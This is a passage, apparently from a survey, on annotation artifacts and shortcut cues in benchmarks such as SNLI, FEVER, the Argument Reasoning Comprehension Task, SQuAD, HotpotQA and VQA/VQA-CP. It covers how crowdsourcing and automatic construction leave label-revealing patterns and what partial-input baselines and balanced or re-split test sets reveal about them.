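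### Written to order, judged or converted

If the writing task creates these cues, datasets made in other ways should have weaker ones. Poliak and colleagues compared ten datasets of three kinds. Workers wrote the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI to fit a label. For five others, people judged existing sentence pairs. Programs converted the last three from datasets built for other purposes.

| Dataset | Where the hypothesis came from | Pairs | Majority | Hypothesis only | Gain (points) |
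|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written to order | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | 35 |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | Written to order | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | 20 |
| SciTail | Judged: a science question and answer made into a statement | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | 7 |
| JOCI | Judged: generated by a program | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | 5 |
| SICK | Judged: a caption altered by rules | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
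| MPE | Judged: a simplified caption of the same or another photo | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged: an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SPR | Converted: a template about who did what | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | 21 |
| FN+ | Converted: one word replaced | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 4 |
| DPR | Converted: a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

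The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by method of construction, mainly because the gain on SPR is as large as the one on MultiNLI. But much of the gain on SPR, which includes the hypotheses about sentience, comes from knowledge of the world. Excluding SPR, the largest gain on a dataset whose hypotheses were not written to fit a label is seven points.

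The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, so the model may have had too few examples to learn from. But MedNLI has only about 14,000 pairs and a gain of 29 points, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation.

Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI and SICK holds more things constant. Both datasets use captions from the same photo collection, and their hypotheses are similar in length and vocabulary. The main difference is that people wrote SNLI's hypotheses freely, while hand-made rules produced SICK's sentences. Tsuchiya thinks this may be why Naive Bayes beat the majority baseline by 29 points on SNLI but did no better than the baseline on SICK.

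But SICK does contain some cues. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a model on SNLI hypotheses and tested it on hypotheses from SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and, unlike accuracy, gives no credit for always choosing the most common label. The model scored 0.85 on SNLI, 0.63 to 0.64 on MultiNLI and 0.63 on SICK. Models trained on SICK itself had only 4,500 examples, more than half of them neutral, and Tsuchiya's predicted "neutral" almost every time. SICK's cues are probably weak, but the zero in the table understates them.

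DPR is an even clearer case of an uninformative zero. Its premises contain an ambiguous pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and each hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of the possible nouns. A reader can tell without the premise that people don't raise dogs because *people* are obedient. The hypothesis contains nearly everything a reader needs, but the model failed to use it.

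Automatic methods can also leave artifacts of a different sort. In FN+, bad grammar became a sign that a hypothesis was not entailed. A program made the false items by replacing a word with one that did not mean the same, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of the hypotheses by hand and found that 88% of those their model had correctly accepted as entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly rejected.

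The hypotheses in MPE began as ordinary captions, so nobody wrote them to fit a label. Among its words that signal contradiction, the most frequent is "sitting", and only 51% of the uses of that word are in contradictions. Of all the methods compared here, writing sentences to fit a label leaves the strongest cues. However, when *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) replaced the writing with automatic pairing, the data was poorer and the results on artifacts were mixed.

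### Stereotypes as a source of quick details

A worker who has to invent a plausible detail about a stranger in an unseen photo may fall back on a stereotype. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) looked for such stereotypes in SNLI a year before the hypothesis-only studies. They also used PMI, but computed it between premise words and hypothesis words to isolate what the workers had added.

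In neutral hypotheses, the words most strongly associated with premises that mentioned women included "gossip", "husbands" and "bridesmaids", while those for men included "supervisors", "contractors" and "engineers". Some individual items are much worse. Asked to write something that might be true given that Muslim worshippers were marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote that they were terrorists.

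The gender stereotypes seemed strongest in neutral hypotheses. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this is because asking for something that "might be true" leaves the most room for assumptions. When a premise gave someone's ethnicity or nationality, workers often wrote the contradiction by replacing it with another. The researchers found weaker associations for race than for gender, but warn that the data may mention race too rarely to reveal them.

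Not all of these associations give away the label. A swapped nationality, for example, is only recognisable next to the premise. But like the telltale words, they arose because workers needed a sentence and used the first thing that came to mind. The language models that Proebsting and Poliak tested reproduced them too. GPT-4's hypotheses associated women with baking and shopping and men with suits and football, although all three models mentioned race much less often than SNLI's workers did.

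## Fact-checking claims, arguments and reading questions

People who wrote inference pairs had to produce a sentence that fitted a label. For other tests, people had to do things like alter a true sentence until it was false, edit a bad step in an argument into a good one, or ask a question about a passage on the screen, and each task left its own kind of cue.

### False claims made from true ones

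*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a fact-checking test of 185,445 claims. For each claim, a system has to find evidence in Wikipedia and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell.

Fifty trained annotators wrote and labelled the claims. Each annotator wrote claims based on a sentence from Wikipedia, then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, making it more specific, making it more general, and replacing something in it with a similar or a dissimilar thing. In the guidelines' example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Obama has never been to the UK before" when negated. Separately, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from looked for evidence and chose the label.

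So unlike SNLI's workers, the writers did not set the labels. But the kind of alteration still strongly influenced the label, because negating a true claim normally makes it false. In trials, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim other than by adding "not". Thorne and colleagues responded by providing more examples and a screen that highlighted any altered claim containing "not", to discourage its use.

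In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of the development set correctly. Always choosing one label would score 33.3%, since the three labels are equally common. NSMN, a leading system that read the evidence, scored only about eight points higher than BERT. Because some claims can be judged from general knowledge, they also trained two versions of a simpler claim-only network. The version with word vectors learned from a large body of text scored 57.3%, and the one with random vectors scored 54.1%, so the knowledge in the word vectors added only about three points.

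To find the giveaway phrases, they used local mutual information (LMI), a relative of the PMI that Gururangan and colleagues used on SNLI. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*,

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l) \cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is the PMI. Multiplying it by how often the phrase and label occur together favours common phrases, so the counts don't need smoothing. In the invented PMI example, "hammock" (10 contradictions) had a higher raw PMI than "nobody" (900 contradictions), but the LMI of "nobody" is about 80 times that of "hammock".

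These are some of the phrases with the highest LMI for refuted claims, in order:

| Phrase | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 83% | 90% |
| "yet to" | 90% | 96% |
| "refused to" | 87% | 97% |
| "failed to" | 88% | 96% |
| "only ever" | 86% | 82% |
| "unable to" | 88% | 95% |

Only about a fifth of all training claims are refuted. "Did not" ranks first despite the highlighting. The other phrases deny something without "not", and the highlighting may have encouraged them, since an annotator avoiding "did not win" can write "failed to win".

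### What happened when the claim stopped helping

A model that sees the evidence may still go mainly by the claim. To test for this, Schuster and colleagues took 239 items and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each, stating a contrary fact. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the evidence agrees. The new claim and the new evidence both make him American. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four items:

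| | Evidence: he is English | Evidence: he is American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: he is English | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: he is American | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim now appears once with each label, so the label can't be predicted from the claim alone. (Researchers later coined the term "contrast sets" for test items made by small edits that change the answer.) On this symmetric test set, where guessing scores 50%, NSMN scored 58.7%, down from 81.8% on the supported and refuted claims of the development set. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

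Cues in the claims probably don't explain the whole drop. Many of the new sentences are false in reality, and BERT's pretraining included Wikipedia, so it had to override what it had learned about Tim Roth. Schuster and colleagues want models to do this because facts change. For example, the claim that the tennis player Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019. Models did use the evidence on FEVER itself. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence.

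Changes to training recovered part of the loss. Schuster and colleagues raised BERT's score to 61.6% by giving extra weight to training claims in which a giveaway phrase had an unexpected label, such as supported claims containing "did not". *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a larger gain of 9.8 points from training BERT alongside a claim-only model, so that BERT learns less from items whose label can be guessed from the claim alone. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the resulting score as 66.3%, 18 points below the same model's score on the ordinary development set.

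FEVER has another cue that a claim-only baseline cannot detect. Claims labelled "not enough info" come without evidence, so training a model on them requires filler text. Thorne and colleagues tried a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page closest to the claim. When they supplied the correct evidence for all the other claims, their model scored 88.0% with random filler and 80.8% with related filler, presumably because a random sentence is obviously off-topic. When the system had to find its own evidence, it did better with related filler, scoring 32.6% against 23.5% with random filler. The model trained on random filler tended to treat any related sentence as supporting or refuting the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) also studies artifacts in how such items are constructed.

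FEVER also remains in use, for instance in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). Some newer datasets use claims that people really made, but claim-only models can do well on those too. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four datasets, three of which contain such claims. On ClimateCheck, which matches climate claims from social media with scientific abstracts, a claim-only network had the highest accuracy (61.8%), ahead of the two best systems from a 2025 fact-checking contest. Usmanova and colleagues think this suggests that the claims' wording reveals their labels. But nobody wrote these claims to be false on purpose, so the pattern may reflect what people on social media tend to get wrong. The contest systems also had to search 394,000 abstracts and often retrieved poor evidence. On SciFact, which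 has expert-written claims and about 5,000 abstracts, the better contest system scored 70.2%, while the claim-only networks scored below 47%.

### Arguments and the word "not"

An argument usually relies on an unstated assumption, which philosophers call a warrant. For example, someone who argues that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it assumes that other search engines don't redirect to Google. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task of the same name, in which a system sees a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In the Google example, the wrong warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

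The claims and reasons came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. Crowd workers first wrote the wrong warrant by imagining how the same reason could support the opposite claim. Workers then created the right warrant by changing the wrong one as little as possible until it supported the original claim.

Habernal and colleagues suspected that this could leave a trace, since editing might make a sentence slightly less coherent. They tested this by having a language model choose the less probable warrant. It scored 61.7% on the development set but only 50.0%, which is chance, on the test set. Human participants averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%.

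BERT seemed to come close to the human average. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained it 20 times from different random starting points, and the best run scored 77.0%. They doubted that it understood the arguments, because it would need to know, for example, that Google is a search engine and how redirects relate to monopolies. They looked instead for cues in the warrants, and defined two measures for a cue such as "not":

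- *Coverage* is the share of all items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue.
- *Productivity* is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is the right one.

Someone who follows the cue whenever it applies, and guesses otherwise, can expect an accuracy of

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{productivity} + \frac{1 - \text{coverage}}{2}$$

The last column applies this formula to the figures for "not" from Niven and Kao.

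| Items | Coverage | Productivity | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.66 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.44 | 0.62 | 55% |
| Test | 0.77 | 0.52 | 52% |
| All | 0.64 | 0.61 | 57% |

"Not" is a useful cue in the training items, and such a cue could arise when workers reverse a sentence with the smallest possible edit. But it is almost useless on the test items, so it alone can't explain a score of 77%. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and productive pairs such as "will not". When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without claim or reason, its best run scored 71.2%, which showed that it uses more than one cue.

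Adding the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains together and conclude that cues account for the entire 77%. The sum doesn't prove this, since there are only 444 test items and the best of 20 runs is partly luck, but their next experiment provides stronger evidence.

They made a mirrored copy of each item by negating the claim, which also reverses the right answer. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so no cue in the warrants alone can help. A model that picks the same warrant whichever claim it is given gets half of the items right. BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50.5% on the mirrored test set and a best score of 53.3%.

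Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This seems right for these 1,210 training items, but the experiment doesn't show that BERT would also have learned nothing about it from better ones. When they included mirrored items in training, BERT scored above chance, which they attribute to cues in the combination of claim and warrant.

### Reading tests with the question or passage missing

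In a reading comprehension test, a system answers a question about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models with either the question or the passage made useless, by pairing passages with the wrong questions or hiding the possible answers in random text. SQuAD's scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that shares words with the gold answer. The other scores are accuracies.

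| Test | Whole item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |

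The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence and offers ten candidates, with the previous 20 sentences as the passage. For verbs and prepositions, the model scored slightly higher with only the gapped sentence than with the passage added, though this model was weaker than the one used for names and nouns. Who-did-What removes a person's name from a news article and uses another article on the same event as the passage. The model's question-only score may come from facts about famous people that it learned in training. Models given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of bAbI's 20 artificial tasks.

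Crowd workers wrote the questions for only one of these tests, SQuAD. Programs made the others, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that such tests are especially prone to overlooked weaknesses, because researchers can publish them without spending much time reading the items. They urged benchmark builders to report question-only and passage-only scores, and some now do. *EpiQAL* (2026), an epidemiology benchmark, reports that removing the document cut one model's exact-match score from 90% to 4% on one part of the test, but only from 64% to 35% on another.

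A program built the CNN test and its larger companion, the *Daily Mail* test, from news articles with bullet-point summaries. It removed a name from a bullet point, and the system being tested had to identify the missing name. The program also replaced all names with numbered markers so that knowledge about the people would not help. This probably explains why the partial scores for CNN are fairly low.

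Chen, Bolton and Manning read 100 of the CNN items for *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016). In 54, one sentence of the article matched or paraphrased the bullet point, and 19 more had partial clues such as shared words. Only two items required several sentences. The other 25 were ambiguous, very hard or spoiled by the program's mistakes about which words referred to whom. A classifier using simple features, such as how often a name appeared and whether its neighbouring words matched those around the gap, scored 67.9% on CNN, higher than any earlier single neural network.

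These regularities arose because a bullet point usually restates one sentence of its article. No one was paid to write right or wrong answers, so better instructions to workers could not have prevented the regularities. Unlike artifacts, which raise scores, the program's mistakes limited how high scores could go, and Chen and colleagues thought their own best systems had nearly reached that limit.

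### Questions that borrow the passage's words

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the phrase that answered each one. A system has to find the same phrase and can hardly guess its exact words without the paragraph, which is why SQuAD's partial-input scores are so low. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four newer, small language models still answered only 2–6% of SQuAD's questions without the paragraph.

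Workers who write questions about a paragraph tend to reuse its words. Rajpurkar and colleagues told workers to use their own words, reminded them at every paragraph and disabled copying and pasting. Even so, *Learning to Ask* (2017) found that, not counting words such as "the", most questions had a word overlap of over 50% with the sentence that answered them. One worker asked "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" about a sentence that begins "Students thronged to Wittenberg". A system can find the answer by looking for the sentence with the same words and taking whatever stands in place of "who".

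Testing a model on only the question or only the passage cannot reveal this cue, because it depends on both. It is also only a partial shortcut, since a simple word-overlap baseline scored 20% F1 and people scored 86.8%. Builders can check for it directly. *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice test on long texts, reports that choosing the option with the most words from the article scores 26.6%, where chance is 25%.

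### Two-paragraph questions that need only one

HotpotQA was meant to make such matching insufficient. Its 113,000 questions are supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. According to *LakeQA* (2026), annotators saw two paragraphs joined by a hyperlink and wrote a question that needed both, or saw paragraphs about two similar things and wrote a question comparing them. In the standard version, a system receives these two paragraphs and eight decoys, which a program chose for their similar wording.

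*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question that asks for the former name of the animal a nature reserve protects. According to one paragraph, the reserve protects bonobos, and according to another, people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so a system can answer from that paragraph without knowing which animal the reserve protects.

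They built a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately, proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest probability. This model cannot combine paragraphs, but it scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. Graduate students could also answer many questions without seeing both necessary paragraphs. On 200 of the questions based on hyperlinks, they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing.

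Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these hyperlink questions by hand:

- 27 really needed both paragraphs.
- 35 needed only one because the decoys were weak, as with the bonobo.
- 26 contained more information than necessary. For example, a question described the founder of a company at length, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 were simple questions about a single fact.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

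So the annotators' wording caused some of the problem, and the automatic choice of decoys caused more of it. The comparison questions were less affected. On those that clearly needed both paragraphs, such as those asking who was born first, the model did little better than chance.

Better decoys were only a partial fix. When Min and colleagues chose decoy paragraphs that their model wrongly thought contained the answer, its score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it with decoys of the same kind, its score rose to 60.1.

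Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, went further and made a model score every sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA's questions, compared with 5.4% by chance. Some of these successes came from questions that borrow words from the sentence with the answer, as in SQuAD. For example, one question asks which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company, and the sentence with the answer contains the words "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office". Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% may overstate how many questions a model could answer by reading one sentence at a time.

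Chen and Durrett also showed that the answer format matters. They turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs as wrong options. A model that saw only the question and options scored 68.0%, while one that also read the paragraphs scored 70.0%. Many of the random options were probably the wrong type of answer, such as a person when the question asked for a city.

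Later dataset builders ran these single-paragraph tests on their own questions. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a single-paragraph BERT scored 8.7 F1 points lower on its questions than on HotpotQA's. HotpotQA now has a second weakness. *GRASP* (2026), which describes the dataset as nearly solved, reports that Google's Gemini gets a competitive score without any paragraphs. It attributes this largely to memorized Wikipedia facts, because Gemini does much worse without paragraphs on MuSiQue, a stricter test of the same kind.

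## Questions about images, written while looking at them

In visual question answering (VQA), a system answers a question about a picture, such as "How many pizzas are shown?" The crowd workers who wrote the questions for the best-known VQA dataset could see the pictures. What they saw affected what they asked, so the wording of a question often reveals its answer, even though these workers, unlike SNLI's, did not have to write a sentence to fit a label.

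### How workers wrote the first VQA dataset

For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues collected three questions about each of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clipart scenes. They told workers that a smart robot could already recognise objects, places and facial expressions, and asked for questions that would stump the robot but that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. In trials, the robot prompt had produced more interesting questions than asking what would stump a toddler or an alien. They also told workers to write only questions that required the picture to answer.

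Ten other workers then answered each question. An answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial credit if one or two did. If six workers say "yes" and four say "no", both answers get full credit.

Despite the instructions, a neural network given only the questions scored 50.4%, while the best model with access to the photos scored 57.8%. Always answering "yes" scored 29.7%. People scored 83.3% with the photos but only 40.8% without them, about ten points below the question-only network. The network had an advantage because it had trained on the dataset and learned which answers usually follow which questions and how those answers are usually phrased. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2015) reported the same pattern on DAQUAR, a much smaller dataset. Its model scored 17.2% without images and 19.4% with them, while people guessing without images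 scored 7.9%.

### Where the language priors come from

A language prior is the tendency of certain answers to follow certain question wordings, whatever the image shows. Most of the examples below come from *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016), and the figure for "white" comes from *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015).

| Question begins | Answer | How often it is correct |
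|---|---|---|
| "What sport is" | "tennis" | 41% |
| "How many" | "2" | 39% |
| "What color are the" | "white" | 23% |
| "Is the man standing" | "no" | 69% |
| "Do you see a" | "yes" | 87% |
| "Is there a clock" | "yes" | 98% |

These priors have different causes. Some reflect the world, since most bananas are yellow. "Tennis" probably leads because the photo collection contains a lot of tennis. But the high rates of "yes" in the last two rows come largely from the writing task. People ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture when they can see one. Workers could ask about thousands of things that a picture lacks, but few of them would come to mind. Researchers call this effect visual priming.

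Visual priming can also favour "no". Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions about the clipart scenes that began "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98%. Many scenes had trees full of leaves, but workers asked about leaves only when a tree was bare. They seem to have asked about whatever stood out, whether it was visible or missing. Other priors came from the clipart itself. The library had no rain, for example, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no".

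One way to reduce visual priming is to hide the picture from the person asking. For *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) paired workers in a live chat. One worker saw only a caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene better, and the other saw the photo and answered. Of the yes/no answers, 47.0% were "yes", compared with 61.4% in VQA. The two datasets differ in other ways, such as the conversational setting, but the lower share is consistent with less visual priming.

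### Why equal numbers of "yes" and "no" are not enough

An obvious repair would be to make each answer equally common across the whole dataset. But a model can still use the question to tell which answer is likelier. Suppose a dataset has 200 questions that begin "Is there a clock" and 500 that begin "Is the man standing", with answers in the proportions that Goyal and colleagues found:

| Question begins | Yes | No | Total | Correct with the best guess |
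|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a clock" | 196 | 4 | 200 | 196 |
| "Is the man standing" | 155 | 345 | 500 | 345 |
| All | 351 | 349 | 700 | 541 |

Overall, the answers are split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", so always answering "yes" gets only 50.1% right. But answering "yes" to the clock questions and "no" to the others gets 541 of 700 right, or 77.3%, without looking at the pictures.

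Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that what matters is the uncertainty in *P(A | Q)*, the probability of each answer given the question. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the conditional entropy:

$$H(A \mid Q) = -\sum_{q} P(q) \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\log_2 P(a \mid q)$$

This is the average uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after reading the question. For yes/no questions, it ranges from 0, when the question determines the answer, to 1, when both answers are equally likely. In the example, the uncertainty is 1.00 bits before reading the question and 0.68 after. Only the picture can resolve the remaining uncertainty, so this number should be high in a test of vision.

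### Balanced pairs, first in clipart and then in photographs

A balanced pair is two items that share a question but have different images and different answers. A model that ignores the image has to give the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong.

Zhang and colleagues made such pairs from yes/no questions about clipart, because workers could edit the scenes. They asked workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. If the question was whether a cloud was covering the sun, a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Ten other workers then answered the question for each new test scene. For about 15% of the balanced test set, their most common answer differed from the one the editor intended. Workers could not suitably edit another 6% of the scenes.

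The table shows how models did when trained and tested on the original items, and when trained and tested on the balanced ones.

| Model | Original | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| Question only | 78.9% | 63.3% |
| Question and whole scene | 78.5% | 71.0% |
| Question and relevant objects | 79.2% | 74.7% |

Seeing the scene improved the score by at most 0.3 points on the original items and by 11.3 points on the balanced ones. On the balanced items, the question-only model did no better than always giving the same answer, which still scores well above 50% because the marking is generous. Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model got both items in a pair right, a measure on which a question-only model always scores zero. The best model got both right for 9.8% of pairs after training on the original items and 34.7% after training on the balanced ones.

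Workers could not edit photographs as easily, so Goyal and colleagues had them look for a second photo instead:

1. A program found the 24 photos most similar to the original, using features from an image recognition network.
2. A worker saw these photos, the question and the original answer, and picked a photo for which the question made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photo had to show a woman.
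3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photo, and their most common answer became its gold answer.

The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images. But for 22% of the original questions, workers could not find a usable photo among the 24. Sometimes the object was too small to have affected the program's choice of photos, and sometimes the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer for the new photo was the same as the original answer. Roughly seven in ten of the original questions were therefore in a true balanced pair.

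### What balancing did to the scores

Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the old and balanced data. Comparing the two middle columns of results helps separate the effect of balancing from the effect of more data, since the full balanced training set is about twice as large as the old one.

| Model | Old training, old test | Old training, balanced test | Balanced training (half), balanced test | Balanced training (full), balanced test |
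|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38% | 24.04% | 24.04% | 24.04% |
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 43.01% |
| Similar model with image | 54.40% | 47.56% | 49.23% | 51.62% |
| Best model (MCB) | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% | 59.14% |

On the old data, the best model scored 12.15 points higher than the question-only model (60.36 against 48.21). On the full balanced data, the gap was 16.13 points (59.14 against 43.01). With a balanced training set about the size of the old one, the gap was 14.61 points, so more than half of the increase did not depend on extra data.

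MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA contest, also has a more powerful design than the question-only model, so seeing the image accounts for only part of this difference. Adding the image to a model similar to the question-only one raised the score by only 6.2 points on the old data and 8.6 on the balanced data. By either comparison, balancing made the image somewhat more useful.

The models trained on the old data lost six or seven points on the balanced test, which suggests that even models with access to the image had relied on language priors. MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. Some of these losses may have occurred because distinguishing two similar photos is also a harder visual task. Goyal and colleagues tested another model on the pairs. After training on the old data, it gave the same answer to both photos 59.9% of the time and got both right for only 13.5% of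 pairs. After training on the balanced data, those figures were 49.4% and 17.7%.

### Why the question-only score stayed high

If every question had a perfect partner, a question-only model could get at most half of the items right, ignoring partial credit. Items without a true partner don't have this limit. With those items included, a question-only model that knew the best single answer to every question could score about 61% on VQA v2, so a score of 43% is well below the maximum.

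The questions without a partner are also likely to be among the easiest to guess. Workers could not find a partner for the question about the yellow banana because its answer is nearly always the same, so the method tends to leave the strongest priors in place.

The marking system also helps the question-only model, especially on yes/no questions. After training on all the available VQA v2 data, the model scored 67.0% on these questions, but always answering "yes" scored 61.2%. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, the question-only model scored 27.4%, compared with 53.4% for MCB.

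Finally, balancing the two answers to each question does not make all answers to a type of question equally common. If a photo of three dogs is paired with one of two dogs, "2" becomes a more common answer to "How many" questions. Goyal and colleagues report that the average entropy of answers within a question type rose by 56%, but Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering*, found that "2" was still the answer to 27% of "how many" questions in the VQA v2 training set, down from 31% before balancing.

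### Giving the training and test sets different priors

VQA v2 also has similar priors in its training and test sets, so a model that learns them in training can still benefit from them on the test set. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this by rearranging the existing questions into new training and test sets with different priors, called VQA-CP (for "changing priors").

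"Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer" re-split the VQA datasets by grouping questions that shared both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if both answers were "white". Each whole group was then put into either the training set or the test set, while ensuring that nearly all the words in the test questions also appeared in training. In the version made from the first VQA dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

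Scores fell sharply when they rearranged VQA v2 this way:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Stacked attention network | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Neural module network | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| MCB | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The neural module network also overtook the stacked attention network. These results are good evidence that the models relied on language priors. The new test still has priors, but those learned in training are now misleading, and a method can exploit that too.

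### How methods could score well on VQA-CP without looking

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easy this was. Because each combination of opening words and answer goes to either the training set or the test set, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignored the picture, read only the opening words of the question, and chose an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its frequency in training. For example, if a type of question had 90 "yes" answers and 10 "no" answers in training, the program would answer "no" 90% of the time.

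This program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, while the best published method in the comparison scored 72.8%. It also beat the published methods on number questions, with 49.3%. It scored almost zero on all other questions because they had too many possible answers.

Teney and colleagues argue that many methods tested on VQA-CP exploited the reversal of the training priors, sometimes without their designers intending it. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This favours whichever version of a model happens to reverse those priors.

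The usual check for side effects also missed the problem. To test whether their methods still worked on questions with ordinary priors, researchers retrained the model on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are much more balanced and there is less of a prior to reverse. To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues trained a standard model to avoid the right answer when given a random picture. Its overall score on the VQA-CP test rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, higher than any published method they listed. After retraining on VQA v2, it scored only 2.7 points below the standard model. Without that retraining, the gap was 10.5 points on questions held out from VQA-CP's own training set.

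They recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out training questions and the test set, and focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, because a blind guess is rarely right on those.

Other researchers found that some methods improved scores for reasons unrelated to their design. Two methods trained models to pay attention to the parts of the image that people had marked as important. According to *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), one of them had a published score of 46.7% on VQA-CP, compared with 40.1% for the model without it. But marking random parts worked about as well, even when those parts changed throughout training, so the improvement can't have depended on the model paying attention to the right parts.

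VQA-CP also tests for only one shortcut, guessing the answer from the question's opening words. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built several test sets with different shifts and found that methods designed for particular shortcuts did not work across all of them.

### Answering without exploring the house

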